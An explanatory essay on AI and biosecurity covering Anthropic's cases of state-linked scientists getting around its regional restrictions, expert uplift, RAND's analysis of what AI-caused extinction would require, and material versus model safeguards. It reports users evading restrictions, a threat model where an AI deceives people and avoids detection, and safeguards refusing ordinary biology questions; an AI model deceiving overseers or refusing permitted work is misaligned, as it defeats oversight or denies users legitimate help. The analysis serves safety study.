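The help researchers received from AI varied. Anthropic's filters confined one researcher to its weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design over several weeks. In another case, a newer model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. This saved time on paperwork, but nobody knows whether it affected the laboratory work. Two further projects went largely unimpeded because Anthropic had designed the filter mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. The design therefore reflected an assumption that the most worrying users lacked expertise.

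Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who said it was impossible to determine whether or how the research was related to a state weapons programme. Koblentz would want to see the scientists' publications, their funding and other evidence that the country had such a programme. In all five cases, people got around Anthropic's regional restrictions. That could be a sign of secrecy, but scientists may also just want the tools their colleagues abroad have.

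Anthropic also examined 30 days of use linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial, and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not regard the five cases as evidence of an imminent threat. The cases are good evidence that well-equipped scientists want help from AI, but not that any of these scientists wanted to hurt anyone.

### Whether experts gain first and most

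Trained biologists may benefit from a new model before novices do, because they ask better questions and catch more of its mistakes. If so, models that do little for novices could already be helping experts a lot, and a policy triggered only when novices succeed would take effect late.

Whether experts also gain the most depends on the measure. Suppose AI raises an expert's chance of finishing a project from 20% to 30%, and a novice's from 0.1% to 0.5%. AI has multiplied the novice's chance by five and the expert's by only 1.5, but it has added 10 percentage points to the expert's chance and only 0.4 to the novice's. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* draws this distinction for states. States may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a modest improvement could matter more when they already have specialists and advanced laboratories. According to the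 review, experts working in their own field are likely to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

Such help could be useful. The same review reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on a test of specialised laboratory troubleshooting, compared with 22.1% for virologists on questions in their own areas. In a written exercise that OpenAI ran in 2024, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of 50 experts by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of 50 students by 0.25 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic later found that biologists with doctorates scored about twice as high on a planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone.

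All of this was desk work, and no published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experienced scientists at the bench. Hong and colleagues recruited only novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* mentions junior researchers who carried out successful gene-editing experiments with an AI system, but without a comparison group, their success doesn't show how much the AI contributed. Experts differ so much in experience that two groups would be hard to match. Researchers could instead give each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without.

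Developers have had to rely on judgement in the meantime. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training but could not replace rare experts.

### Willingness as a bottleneck

One reply is that experts are few, visible and mostly unwilling. If a country has 1,000 novices for every expert, and the same tiny share of each group wants to kill large numbers of people, an expert must be 1,000 times as likely as a novice to succeed for the two groups to pose equal risks. That is possible, since a novice's chance may be close to zero, but it is a large difference to require. Experts also have employers and colleagues who might notice something odd. They are less likely to notice when an expert's ordinary work looks much like preparation for an attack, as it would have for the army scientist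 whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

Willingness is a non-informational bottleneck in its own right, because better instructions don't make a scientist want to kill people. It matters most when a project needs several specialists. Suppose a leader needs five, and each would agree with a probability of 20%. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is

$$0.2^5 = 0.00032$$

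or about 1 in 3,000. If AI can do the work of three of them, the leader needs only two people to agree, and the chance is 4%, which is 125 times as high. Real leaders approach people they expect to say yes, and can try someone else after a refusal, so the true gain would probably be smaller. But every refusal also leaves behind a person who might go to the police.

Leaders can also hide the purpose of the work. Anthropic writes that Biopreparat, the organisation behind the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Any who were unwilling to build weapons could not hold the programme back as long as they didn't know what they were building.

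An AI model that refuses to help restores some of the protection that a reluctant colleague would have given. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the Yemeni group's requests. Reliable refusals matter more as AI takes over more of the work that used to need accomplices.

### One success may be enough

A limit on the number of attempts does not limit the damage from one success. Suppose a shortage of X allows five attempts a year at either of two harms, and AI raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%. The expected number of successes rises from 0.05 to 0.1 a year in both cases, but the consequences are very different:

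| Harm | Damage from one success | Average added damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Pandemic | $1 trillion | $50 billion |

The same bottleneck is therefore much more reassuring about fraud than about a pandemic. Frauds are also common enough for banks to notice when more succeed. If AI raised the rate of deliberate pandemics from one every twenty years to one every ten, decades might pass before anyone could tell from the record.

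### What extinction would require

In 2025, three researchers at RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their report at length.

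| Scenario | Main obstacle | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People are too numerous and dispersed for the world's 12,000 or so warheads to kill them all | No plausible route to extinction |
| Engineered pandemic | Some communities would isolate themselves | The team could not rule it out |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | Somebody would have to make a few hundred megatons of powerful greenhouse gases undetected | A true extinction threat, but the role of AI is unclear |

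The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep working without people to maintain it

The attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. The last is especially hard, because the power supply and other infrastructure that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down as people died. Physical control is also difficult for now. In the pandemic scenario, AI would need either human helpers or robots capable of general work. A separate RAND paper on robotics warns that this could change, because millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

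These obstacles offer much less protection against disasters short of extinction. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The difficulty of reaching isolated survivors would not protect everyone else. A human attacker who uses AI also doesn't need a system that has its own objective or can outlast its engineers. An AI system or a group seeking control could stop once people gave in, which might happen after relatively few deaths.

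### Guarding materials, models or both

If a harm depends on a scarce input, governments and companies can guard the input without controlling what people know. Fissile material is the clearest example. Guarding the input works whichever AI model an attacker uses, including one running on the attacker's own computer.

Such checks burden honest customers, who have to prove who they are and wait while somebody looks into a flagged order. Offenders may also go elsewhere, as many sellers of counterfeit goods did when they lost their bank accounts. A check therefore works best when there are few other sources and all of them apply it.

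Vermeer favours protections of this kind. He opposes shutting down AI development because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He would reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and improve pandemic surveillance. These measures would help whether the threat came from AI or people. He also supports AI safety research. The life scientists and technology executives who called for compulsory DNA synthesis screening in June 2026 likewise want stronger checks on materials and customers. But these checks do little to stop a state laboratory that already has what it needs.

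Restrictions on models can affect such a laboratory if it still wants to use the model. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the five cases but objected that its efforts were voluntary. Gounder quotes him as complaining that no US policy requires developers to evaluate their models for biological risks. Some people go further and would halt AI development as a precaution, which Vermeer argues against.

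Model restrictions hinder legitimate users too. The newsletter writer thezvi says in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a very broad range of ordinary biology questions triggered Fable 5's safeguards, and that the weaker Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Restrictions can also shift misuse to other models. One operator whom Anthropic banned was back within days, and sent some requests to another company's model. Specialised biological tools are even harder to restrict. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an analysis in which 61.5% of the tools classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

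That review argues for protecting both models and materials, with stricter duties for developers, laboratories and suppliers as capabilities grow. Anthropic has acted on both, since it filters its models and its chief executive signed the call for DNA screening. Having both protections helps most if they stop different people, because the second adds little if those who pass the first can usually pass the second too. An insider with a laboratory and a legitimate reason to use an unfiltered model might easily pass both.

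Model restrictions also increasingly depend on identity checks. Anthropic concludes from the five cases that filters cannot reliably detect a user's intent when the research has both good and bad uses. It would offer its most powerful biological capabilities only to users whose accounts and institutions it can verify. A capable scientist without a well-known employer could then have trouble getting the best models as well as materials.
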